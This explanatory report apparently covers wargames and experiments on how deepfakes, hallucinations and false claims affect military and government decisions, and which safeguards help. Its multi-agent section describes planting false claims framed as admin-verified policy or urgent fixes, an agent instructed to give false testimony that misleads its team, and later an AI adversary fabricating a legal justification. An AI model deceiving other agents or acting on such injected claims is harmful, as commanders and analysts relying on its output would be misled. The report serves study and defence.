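*With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, published by the trade outlet Biometric Update, repeats the company's account and adds that the planners' task was to tell good AI from bad, but Rauschenbach never describes the task that way. The difference matters because planners who attacked despite orders to look for fakes would have performed much worse than planners who had not been warned.

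NATO's public accounts do not confirm the story. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) briefly describes an experiment on the "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence", held in Portugal in September 2025 with eight supporting experts and three companies, from France, Britain and the United States. This was probably part of the same work, since the subject and date fit, but NATO did not name the companies. If the eight experts were the players, there can have been only one or two teams.

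The programme ended with demonstrations in Istanbul in October. Neither NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) nor NATO Communications and Information Agency's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) mentions a deepfake or an order to attack. The experiment is also not among the four results highlighted the next February in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026).

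This omission is weak evidence against the company's account, because the articles are short summaries of successes and NATO has little reason to publicize that its planners believed a fake. NATO did list cognitive warfare among its topics for experiments in 2026, so it evidently thought the subject needed more work.

A follow-up could also use a more realistic setting. In a June 2026 article in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CogWar Newsletter*, Tanna Krewson argues that people care more about whether information suits their identity than whether it is accurate, and asks NATO to write wargames that exploit identity and grievance. If Krewson is right, a fake about an invented region may influence players less than one about their own country. The effect Rauschenbach reports could then be an underestimate, though the study has other weaknesses.

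### When the AI assistant makes the mistake

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which an error arose that nobody had planted. A team of staff officers was planning a campaign for the army's Pacific command with Donovan, an AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments, but the players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it.

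Donovan's plan looked sound but required resources that the team did not have. The players built on it and realised only 30 minutes into play that it would not work. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

This is a case of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they hear. The players could have found the error immediately by comparing the plan with their own resources, so it was easier to catch than a forged document. They eventually found it, and only one player is on record as deferring to the machine afterwards. A colleague's flawed first draft might have anchored the team just as firmly. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

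Wilcox and Metcalf are less cautious about a second exercise, on 1 July, in which army strategists in training proposed US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason its way to a possibility for which it has no precedent. One exercise can't support such a general claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too and the scenario never mentioned it. The exercise also used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

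The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not simply follow it. The omission is still instructive, because a supervisor who checks statements against their sources can find a false one but not a missing consideration. Somebody has to know the subject well enough to notice what was left out.

The CIA and In-Q-Tel have run games to learn how intelligence officers might work with such assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people devised a strategy for a geopolitical crisis between countries with invented names. Each player chose a GPT-4o assistant with a particular temperament, such as a "Pacifist" that preferred the least aggressive option or a "Tactician" that focused on immediate problems.

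The players who answered the survey liked the assistant. All of them agreed that it "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so probably only four of the six players answered, which also fits the average rating of 4.25 out of 5.

The chat logs are more informative than the survey. Only one player, who had much more experience than the others in writing instructions for AI, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. The others used their assistants often and were generally receptive to the advice. This resembles the experiments in which people's opinion of a chatbot's accuracy had little to do with its real accuracy, although the organisers of this exercise did not measure accuracy.

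Much of what the assistants said could not have been checked for accuracy, because they had to make up details about the imaginary countries. Brennan and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as an advantage in a wargame. If an assistant gives an invented navy 12 frigates, the answer can fit the story but can't be true or false. To the extent that the players were judging such details, "seemed accurate" means only that the answers were plausible. But the assistants also mixed in facts about the real world, which the players could have asked them to support.

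In a trial before the main game, the organisers used Mistral 7B, a small model whose knowledge stopped in 2022, and several players asked it about current events as though it were a search engine. The model also tended towards negotiation, even when the organisers had given it a temperament that should have favoured something else. An officer who saw only one of its answers would probably mistake this tendency for a judgement about the crisis.

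The team plans to add declassified documents and made-up intelligence reports to later games. It could then plant false items and see whether players who ask for sources catch more of them.

### Confidence and doubt in a nuclear crisis

Schneider and colleagues had enough teams to compare. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state after an equally strong neighbour had seized one of its border regions. In a second, more violent crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Some teams could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and temporarily prevent a launch, some learned that the neighbour could do this to them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

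None of the game's handouts contained a falsehood, and the weakness concerned the ability to launch weapons, not the accuracy of reports. The game is still relevant to corrupted information because it shows what leaders may do when they doubt a system they depend on or trust one too much.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 21 percent of the teams that could hack the enemy and were not vulnerable to hacking themselves used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of the teams that could hack but were also vulnerable. None of the teams without the hacking ability did. If the four groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent roughly nine teams. By chance alone, all nine would have the hacking ability, or all nine would lack it, about three times in a thousand. The difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance.

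Doubt mostly made players more careful. Among those whose team had the weakness but not the hacking ability, 60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said it had encouraged nuclear restraint. But some teams responded by giving lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems the authority to launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a false report of a successful hack could start a nuclear war before the cabinet had a chance to check it.

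The players were much less sceptical of their own weapon. Schneider and colleagues had described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain terms, yet 82 percent of the teams with only the weapon used it in the second crisis, as did 92 percent of those with both. Over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon also wrote one into their plans, and many made it central, although their handouts stated that they had no access to the enemy's system. Nobody had deceived these teams, and they could have corrected the mistake by checking the handout.

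The percentages are poor predictions of what a real cabinet would do, because the weapon was unrealistically powerful and the players had limited nuclear expertise. The comparison between the groups is still the strongest evidence from any of these exercises that confidence in a technology can make a crisis more dangerous than doubt would.

A smaller experiment tested how missing information about a rival's AI affects decisions in a crisis. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, run in early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years in national security responded to a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The organisers randomly chose who received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and who was told only that these were unknown. The two groups' first responses did not differ significantly, though the players without an estimate talked more about using diplomacy to reduce their uncertainty.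 Because there were only 29 players and they discussed their options in groups, the experiment could have missed a large effect. It therefore offers little support for CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

### Officials who had to rely on others

In December 2023, the White House tested how senior officials would respond to a deepfake they already knew was fake. Lyngaas's *Biden officials confront limits of federal response in exercise preparing for 2024* reconstructs the drill from four anonymous sources. The second-ranking officials of the FBI, the CIA, and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security spent nearly an hour on an AI-made video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. In the scenario, Chinese operatives had made the video, but the officials also had to consider what to do if they weren't sure who had made it.

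The participants worried that a public denial would draw more attention to the video. They also feared that if an American had made it, a federal denial would look like interference in the election or a restriction of free speech. They eventually chose to leave any public correction to state election officials, and nobody offered their own agency as the federal lead.

There were good reasons to let the states correct falsehoods publicly, since they run the elections and many voters trust them more than the federal government. But CNN also asked all 50 states how they were preparing for deepfakes, and fewer than half of the 33 that replied mentioned any specific training, policy or programme. A state also has to know about a falsehood before it can correct it, and after Russian hackers scanned the states' computer systems in 2016, the states didn't find out for many months.

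The drill illustrates that people can recognise a falsehood and still fail to correct it. One official complained that the government was "tied up in knots" over such cases. That is one person's opinion, and the sources described a discussion with no real election at stake. Still, four people agreed on the outline of the drill, which makes their account better evidence than one insider's story.

Cabinets can also struggle when they can't verify what a company tells them about its own AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that the research institute RAND Europe ran with partners in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers during a wave of cyberattacks. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer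 had received public money and support, to carry out the attacks.

The ministers had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on the developer's assessment, which might be biased. They also had a motive to believe it, because acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. In the second half of the exercise, a rival model appeared that had few safeguards and could be downloaded by anyone. The government then lost even the limited influence it had over FlowGPT's developer.

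Ministers who doubted the developer's assessment could only go back to the company, whereas an analyst who doubts a chatbot's summary can open the document behind it. The organisers did not report that the developer lied, but ministers would have had the same difficulty checking a false assessment. They also lacked an agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding to it.

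The same difficulties came up in three countries, so they are less likely to be peculiar to one group. However, all three groups played the same scenario, and the conflict between the government and its favoured company was deliberately written into it.

### NATO games with nothing false in them

Other NATO exercises have tested whether AI improves planning, without giving the players false information. The Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* describes a game in Slovenia in September 2025. Participants played a historical battle once without a NATO chatbot and once with it, then repeated both games with mountain troops in place of ordinary infantry. The centre concluded that AI support significantly improved the results, but gave no scores. If the players always began without the chatbot, as the description suggests, they may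 have done better with it because they already knew the battle.

In November 2025 NATO's training centre in Stavanger tested how well AI could run and support a wargame. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the AI told a coherent story when it played alone but made critical procedural mistakes. It taught people the rules well but was worse at following them until the organisers rewrote the rules in a more structured form. The AI's procedural mistakes were a form of false output, but the organisers were assessing the AI and did not report how often the people working with it noticed them.

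The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about an Arctic conflict in which AI played Russia against a team of NATO allies. The organisers wanted to know whether the AI could pursue consistent aims over several turns and behave in ways that experts would find realistic. An exercise on corrupted information would instead need to present experts with something that looks realistic but is wrong.

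These are reasonable questions for an alliance deciding whether to adopt a tool. But when the advice is always sound, the team that follows it without checking will do best and finish first, so such games can reward teams for not checking, a habit that causes trouble when the advice is wrong. The organisers in Slovenia could have tested for this by playing the battle again with new teams and having the chatbot tell half of them that a blocked mountain pass was open. They would then have learned how much the chatbot helped teams when it was right and harmed them when it was wrong.

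### What recurs, and what only one exercise found

The most consistent finding, across exercises with different people, countries and kinds of information, is that responsibility was divided or unclear. The players with FakeFinder argued over whose failure it was, no agency at the White House drill volunteered to lead, and the European ministers depended on a company to tell them how bad the problem was. The organisers encouraged such arguments by giving the players different jobs and asking them to agree on a response, but real governments divide responsibility in much the same way.

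Players also tended to accept an answer before finding out what it was based on. Only one of the six in the CIA's game asked for sources, and the War College team adopted a plan without checking it against its resources. The teams that invented a cyber weapon made a similar mistake without AI, which suggests that removing the chatbot would not prevent it.

Time pressure came up in both the FakeFinder session and the NATO experiment, but neither included a slower version for comparison. More time would probably not solve every problem, since none of the officials at the White House offered to take the federal lead in telling the public, even though they faced no real deadline.

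Other results appeared in only one exercise each. Only Schneider and colleagues found that teams responded to doubt by delegating the power to launch nuclear weapons. They based this on some teams' written plans and did not report how common it was. The White House drill was the only one in which participants knew from the start that a video was fake and struggled over whether to say so.

Only Reality Defender has reported planners ordering an attack because of a deepfake. The FakeFinder team made a related mistake by passing on bad intelligence, but it argued about its doubts first and ordered no attack. NATO could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing how many planners took part, what they knew about possible fakes, and what any group that didn't see the video decided.

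## What happens when AI agents do the staff work?

When AI agents do the staff work, one false claim can spread to the whole team, especially if it starts with the agent that coordinates the others or sounds like an official instruction. Agents correct many ordinary mistakes in one another's drafts, but they are much worse at correcting false claims about things that only another agent has seen. Researchers also use AI to play the staff in wargames. These simulations are easy to repeat, but the models in the experiments below were poor substitutes for people.

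### How a claim passes between agents

An AI agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools such as a search engine. In a multi-agent system, software gives several agents different roles, such as researcher, drafter and reviewer, and shows each agent some of what the others have written. An agent's context is everything it can read when it writes. If the researcher wrongly writes in its notes that a harbour has no air defences, that sentence enters the drafter's context, and the drafter may base a plan on it.

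In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a false claim spreads through such teams. They count an agent as adopting the claim if its output states or depends on it. An agent that recommends flying low over the harbour because it is undefended has adopted the claim, even if it never repeats the sentence, but an agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not. They measure the share of agents that have adopted the claim at a given point, and define a false consensus as that share staying above a chosen threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds.

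What happens depends partly on whose work each agent reads. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a coordinator exchanges messages with workers that don't read one another's messages. In a mesh, every agent reads everything.

### A small cascade by hand

In one example, a coordinator and three workers form a star network. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim has a two-thirds chance of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and no agent ever drops it. Xie and colleagues fitted almost exactly these values to their tests with five-agent stars.

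If the coordinator starts with the claim, one of the four agents (25 percent) has adopted it. Each worker has a two-thirds chance of adopting it in the first round, so on average three of the four agents (75 percent) have it after that round. Each worker has only a one-in-nine chance of not adopting it by the end of the second round, so the average rises to 92 percent.

If a worker starts with the claim, it can reach the other workers only through the coordinator. After one round, the coordinator has a two-thirds chance of having adopted it and the other workers can't have seen it, so the team average is 42 percent. After two rounds, the chance is eight-ninths for the coordinator and four-ninths (two-thirds of two-thirds) for each other worker, which raises the average to 69 percent. If false consensus requires 70 percent for two rounds in a row, the average team has reached it by then when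 the coordinator starts with the claim, but not yet when a worker does.

The general formula is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))]

Here s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, β is the chance of passing it on and δ is the chance of dropping it. The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. The formula treats two agents that repeat a claim as two separate attempts to persuade, even if both got it from the same place, which is the weakness behind circular reporting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of the same problem and propose that each agent record the evidence that changed its conclusions.

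Xie and colleagues also derive an early-warning test from the formula. A claim that few agents hold should spread if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how strongly the connections feed messages back around the team. In the star above, δ is zero and ρ is √3, so β × ρ is about 1.15 and the claim should spread. The test fails for one-way chains, where nothing loops back. It predicts no growth because ρ is zero, but false claims spread through nearly all of the chains they tested. This is a serious gap for armies and intelligence agencies, where the path from analyst to commander is mostly a chain.

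### How often the whole team adopted the claim

Xie and colleagues tested how far one error would spread through teams of three or four AI agents. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions and repeated the test in six widely used software frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the notice. In the sixth, a chain of agents, an average of 89 percent did. Making one agent a reviewer or quality checker did not reliably stop the spread.

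This was a harsh test, because developers train language models to follow their instructions. The spread also depended heavily on where the claim started. In two star-shaped teams, a claim planted with the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted with a worker had average adoption rates of only 10 and 16 percent. The simple formula would have predicted that the worker's claim would spread more slowly, but not that its spread would be so limited. The coordinators seldom passed the worker's claim on, so a coordinator can limit the spread of a falsehood that starts with a worker.

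In a separate experiment, the team delivered the false claim in an ordinary message and checked whether the agents' final product relied on it. When the message simply stated the claim, it corrupted no more than 12 percent of the final products in most settings, but 47 percent in one. When the message presented the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it corrupted 85 to 100 percent in five of the six frameworks and 32 to 52 percent in the sixth. Presenting the claim as an urgent security fix worked about as well. An official tone seems to make agents more likely to accept a claim, much as a serial number and fixed headings make human readers more likely to trust an intelligence product.

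Asking each agent to review its own output before sending it kept only 32 percent of the final products free of the claim. A filter between the agents kept 89 to 94 percent free of it on average, depending on how strict the filter was. It split every message into single claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, sent back any that contradicted those, and labelled the ones it couldn't settle. The strictest version took 218 seconds per usable result, compared with 92 for self-review, and processed more than four times as much text. When the researchers left the detection on but turned off the blocking, only 3 percent of the products stayed free of the claim.

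A filter can keep the infection rate low and still be of little use. Two rival filters kept 76 and 79 percent of the products clean, but mostly by halting the work, so only 16 and 11 percent of the runs ended with a product that was both clean and usable. The successful filter could draw on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. An intelligence staff would often lack such a reference, since none exists for subjects like last night's movements in a foreign port.

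### Teams that corrected their own mistakes

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B answered questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, in 500 chains of two or three agents. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers scored every answer for hallucination from 0 to 1 by comparing its claims with reference facts and asking an AI judge. The score is an index, not the share of claims that were false.

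In the three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last (lower is better). When the researchers followed individual claims from one answer to the next, they found that agents had corrected 35 percent and weakened another 19 percent. Another 21 percent were hallucinations that survived, and 7 percent were hallucinations that got worse. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents also deleted claims or "corrected" true ones.

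The headline figures probably exaggerate the benefit of chaining agents. The reported averages are consistent only with three-agent chains in which GPT-5.3, which had the worst hallucination score, always went first and Llama, which had the best, always went last. Some of the decline in the score would then reflect the change of model. Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order, and GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first. Reading the earlier answers therefore seems to have helped, though by less than the main result suggests.

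These findings conflict less with those of Xie and colleagues than they first appear to. Language models learn about photosynthesis in training, so a later agent can recognise an earlier agent's mistake, but it can't know from training whether a project changed its data source last week. Staff work includes both kinds of claim. An agent might well notice a wrong figure for the range of a famous missile, but it would have no way of knowing that a colleague had misreported the cargo of a particular ship. Jamshidi and colleagues planned tests with planted errors and longer chains, which would have allowed a more direct comparison, but their paper gives no results for them.

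### One false witness

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on claims they could learn about only from one another. The study used 120 short stories in which people move an object from one container to another. Five agents each knew about some of the moves, and together they knew enough to work out where the object ended up. They exchanged testimony, discussed it publicly for three rounds and then voted in private. All five ran on the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

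Exactly two agents in each story had seen the last move. In one version both were honest, and in the other the researchers told one of them to give a false account. In both versions, they excluded that agent's vote and checked whether at least three of the other four agents voted the same way.

With an honest witness, 72.5 percent of the 360 runs ended with a majority for the right place, compared with 14.2 percent with a false witness. About half of the failed runs with a false witness ended with a majority for the false place, and the rest ended without agreement. Before hearing any testimony, agents in both versions had mostly answered that they did not know.

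Discussion did little to correct the effect of the deception. In the honest version, the three rounds raised the share of correct majorities by 11 percentage points. In the deceptive version, they mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the wrong answer, raising the share of wrong majorities by 16 points. The true evidence was available throughout, and the three agents that had not seen the last move cited the two witnesses about equally often. But by the last round, 71 percent of these agents' statements endorsed the false testimony and 25 percent endorsed the true testimony.

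The false claim continued to mislead the other agents after the deceiver had left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion. When it left without saying anything, the other four still found the right answer in 93 of 120 runs, so they had enough evidence without it. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they succeeded in only 37. In the last round, 273 honest agents across those runs were still citing the absent witness's story, and 197 of them accepted its conclusion. Removing a compromised agent from a team therefore isn't enough, because somebody also has to find and withdraw what it told the others.

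Adding three observers that had no evidence of their own made the group more cautious. When the observers only read the record afterwards, they reached 18 wrong majorities, compared with 51 among the participants, and almost the same number of right ones as the participants. When they joined the discussion, wrong majorities across the whole group fell by 90 percent, but right majorities also fell. That tradeoff would be worth making before a missile strike, but not for a staff that has to warn of an invasion.

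The fall from 72.5 to 14.2 percent reflects more than gullibility. In a third of the stories, the deceiver invented an extra move after the true last one. The others may have had no evidence against this move, and a careful person might have believed it too. Yan and colleagues also limited how much the models could reason before answering. They switched reasoning off entirely for DeepSeek-v4-pro and allowed GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 only a little.

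### Experts and language models in the same crisis

An experiment with a team of agents gives direct evidence about AI staff, because the agents are much like those an institution would use. But when agents stand in for human players, researchers have to show that they behave like people. Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford University compared models with people in their game about a crisis near Taiwan. The 48 teams of national security experts played the game, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 simulated games per variant of the set-up, with nearly the same briefing. In each simulated game, a single model wrote the conversation of all six team members.

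The players could choose from 21 actions over two stages. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts'. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were no closer to people by this count. But the count doesn't show which actions differed, and GPT-3.5 was more inclined than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. That inclination grew when the researchers gave it the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

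The researchers also told half of the teams that the new AI weapon had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 percent of tests, and the other half 95 to 99 percent. The difference had no significant effect on what the experts recommended or on what any of the models did. The human result suggests that stating a system's error rate may not make people use it more carefully. With so few teams, however, the game could have detected only a large effect.

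The conversations were the least human part of the simulation. The simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed and seldom responded to one another except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. The weapon's accuracy was one of the few subjects the players debated, but the debate did not measurably change the decision. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference either. Longer simulated conversations, however, made the choices more aggressive.

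Other settings also affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral 7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. An instruction of under 50 words, telling it to think about de-escalation before acting, cut the score by 57 percent. They conclude that users can control such models and that calls to restrict them are premature.

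Their result also weakens the case for using simulated crises to predict real ones, since one sentence from the organisers can more than halve the escalation. They ran only ten games per setting, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that did nothing while a neighbour invaded it could have scored very well.

### An AI opponent for NATO attachés

AI played only the adversary in the Arctic game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve countries had to respond to a scenario in which Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, identified by the institute as "4.0", chose Russia's moves over five turns. Its instructions gave Russian institutions different weights and penalised escalation.

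The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found that the AI combined military, economic and diplomatic pressure coherently and put the allies in difficult positions. They also thought it was too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, which the institute attributes partly to the instructions it gave the AI. These are informed opinions about plausibility, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

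Some of the AI's factual errors reached the players because the game master checked its moves only for obvious mistakes. It cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. The institute lists these errors as weaknesses, but it praises a legal justification that the AI fabricated, because it provoked a useful debate among the allies. A player who hears a false legal claim from a simulated Russia can't tell whether it is a realistic bluff or a hallucination. To study how staff handle falsehoods, organisers would need a record of which ones they had intended.

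### What simulated staffs can show

The best reason to simulate a staff is that AI agents can play a game as often as necessary, with no officers to recruit. Detecting a small effect in the harbour game would take nearly 3,000 people. But more games only give a more precise estimate of what the model does. If a model orders a strike in 50 percent of games and real officers would do so in 20 percent, ten thousand more games won't reduce the 30-point error.

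Simulation is also good for comparing ways of organising a team. Researchers can move a falsehood from the coordinator to a worker, cut a link or add three observers while keeping everything else the same, which a working headquarters would be unlikely to allow. The results apply fairly directly to teams of AI agents, but for people they only suggest what to test. An army that can afford only 50 games with human players could first use agents to find out which falsehoods and team structures make the most difference, then test those with people.

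It is unclear how far stronger models would change these findings. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B are several generations behind the models of late 2026, and Xie and colleagues do not name the model behind their agents. In the Stanford game, the simulated discussions improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the choices matched the experts' less often. Yan and colleagues used the newest models in these experiments. Their Grok-4.5 team found the right answer more often than any other team when everyone was honest, but less often than any other when one witness was not. Its accuracy fell by 79 percentage points. Being good at combining evidence evidently did not make it good at spotting false evidence. More time to reason might have helped, but the experiment did not test that.

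Simulated staffs are worst at reproducing the effects of rank, fear and career concerns, which helped delay the CIA's withdrawal of Curveball's reports. An agent has no superior who can end its career, and models that produce the same decisions for pacifist and sociopathic characters are unlikely to capture what a captain leaves out when briefing a general. The specialists who reviewed the Arctic game noticed the same gap. In the AI's version of Russia, there were no bottlenecks and nobody softened bad news before passing it up the hierarchy. Organisers could add such behaviour through the instructions, for example by telling one agent to tone down its doubts whenever it reports to a senior. The simulation could then show the effects of that behaviour, but not how often real staff behave that way.

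## Which safeguards stop a false report, and what do they cost?

Evidence that reaches the institution by a separate route stops the widest range of false reports. It is expensive because somebody has to maintain that route for years before anyone needs it. Labels, confidence ratings and automated checks cost less, but each stops only certain kinds of falsehood, and there is little evidence of how well several of them work.

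### Rereading the evidence, or finding other evidence

Before an institution does something it can't undo, someone can reread the material behind the report, as officials did before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. This exposes hallucinations and careless summaries, but it takes an expert's time and requires access to files that agencies prefer to keep closed. To catch a stale record or a good forgery, the institution needs to check a source that the error could not have reached.

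The United States had such a channel on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the warning satellites and radars directly and found no missiles, and the alarm ended.

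The check worked because the false data had entered the computers that combined the sensors' reports, not the sensors themselves. Suppose false displays are 100 times as common as real attacks, and a satellite network would miss a real mass attack one time in 100. When the display shows an attack, the odds are 100 to 1 against a real one. If the satellites show nothing, the odds rise to 10,000 to 1 against. If an equally reliable radar network that fails independently also shows nothing, they rise to a million to 1. If the officers had only looked at a second screen connected to the same computer, they would have seen the same missiles, and the odds would have stayed at 100 to 1.

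The reviews before the Minab strike were more like that second screen. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military label stayed high as the label passed from intelligence staff to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. They all worked from the same classification. Just Security writes that Centcom officers reportedly built the strike coordinates from the old DIA data without checking it against current imagery.

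NORAD's officers could check the report only because the country had already paid for separate sensor networks. A police force can't afford anything similar, but it can often check a report against another organization's information, as West Midlands Police could have done by phoning their colleagues in London.

### Compulsory vetting

Formal target vetting could have given the reviewers of the Minab site a second look at the evidence, but US doctrine makes it optional. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether Centcom used it before the strike. Making the check compulsory addresses the problem that people skip optional checks when they are in a hurry.

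Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources, taking advice on the civilian surroundings and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. Nobody has published error rates with and without these steps, so the argument for them relies on reasoning and individual disasters. The Biden administration built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

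Vetting takes a lot of work when the files are old. In the mid-2010s, according to the Los Angeles Times, some of the target data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years out of date, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. The later effort on North Korea also needed new satellite pictures. If vetting one target takes an analyst two hours, for example, 1,000 targets take 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 people. An army with a month to plan a war can manage that. If it has only two days, staff will probably sign off on targets without doing the compulsory check, unless the rule also limits the strike list to targets they have had time to vet.

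The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Under an updated section, commands should issue guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target. The Joint Staff called this a "key update", but because the wording is "should" and "consider", a command in a hurry still has a lot of discretion.

### Linked databases

A different failure at Minab was that a correction existed but did not reach the people who needed it. A link between the analyst's tool and the official target database would have addressed this. Without that link, the note depended on word of mouth, and the New York Times reported that the analyst told one other person.

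The revised doctrine calls for everyone involved in targeting to share standardised data instead of relying on local databases, but states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged". The long delays to the new database, MARS, give some idea of how hard this is to do.

Linking the systems would also spread mistakes further. If an analyst wrongly notes that a missile depot has become a school, every command would see the error at once. Even with the link, a note could easily go unread among thousands of stale files. It would help more if an unresolved note blocked any strike on the target until somebody had accepted or rejected the note in writing. Planners would dislike this, because a single mistaken note could hold up a legitimate strike.

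### Labels and sources

Labeling AI-written passages addresses the problem in the ship case, where recipients treated a chatbot's claim as regular intelligence. US intelligence agencies already have a sourcing rule, Intelligence Community Directive 206, which requires finished analytic products to cite their sources and describe anything that might affect the sources' quality. But an endnote could accurately cite a cargo manifest without telling the reader that only a chatbot had interpreted it.

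In October 2024 the Biden White House prohibited agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of its source. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a review of the policies that came from it, which put the rule in doubt. Even under the rule, an analyst who rewrote one paragraph of a chatbot's draft could argue that the report no longer rested solely on AI and so needed no warning.

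Labels change behaviour, as the *Black Box Warfare* experiment with Israeli soldiers showed, but not necessarily for the better. A bare "AI-assisted" label may make readers distrust everything that carries it, and readers will probably stop noticing it once most reports carry it. A useful label would identify the AI-written passage, the model that wrote it and the documents the model used, because sources help readers tell right suggestions from wrong ones. It would also let an officer see that three apparently independent reports came from one model. Recording these details takes analysts time, though software could do most of it automatically.

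Sourcing rules could also cover the models themselves. In Breaking Defense, Mark Ginsberg argues that where accuracy matters, nobody should trust a model's output unless they can verify what it was trained on. He also wants models tested for the influence of hostile training data, which no label on a finished report can reveal. Applied strictly, the verification rule would exclude most commercial models, because their developers don't publish their training data. The Pentagon would lose tools its staff use every day to prevent an attack that nobody has yet documented in a military system. Testing is a more reasonable request, although it may miss a dormant backdoor.

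### Stated confidence and structured techniques

Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives words of probability fixed meanings, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. It also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, and not to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence. These rules reduce the kind of misunderstanding that arose over the phrase "a serious possibility" in 1951.

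The scale can't stop writers from understating the doubt in a conclusion that depends on several steps. If two steps are each "likely", the chance that both hold is between 30 and 64 percent, so the conclusion may be "unlikely" by the directive's definition. Stated confidence also describes only what the writer believes, so an analyst who trusts a chatbot will honestly report high confidence in a hallucination.

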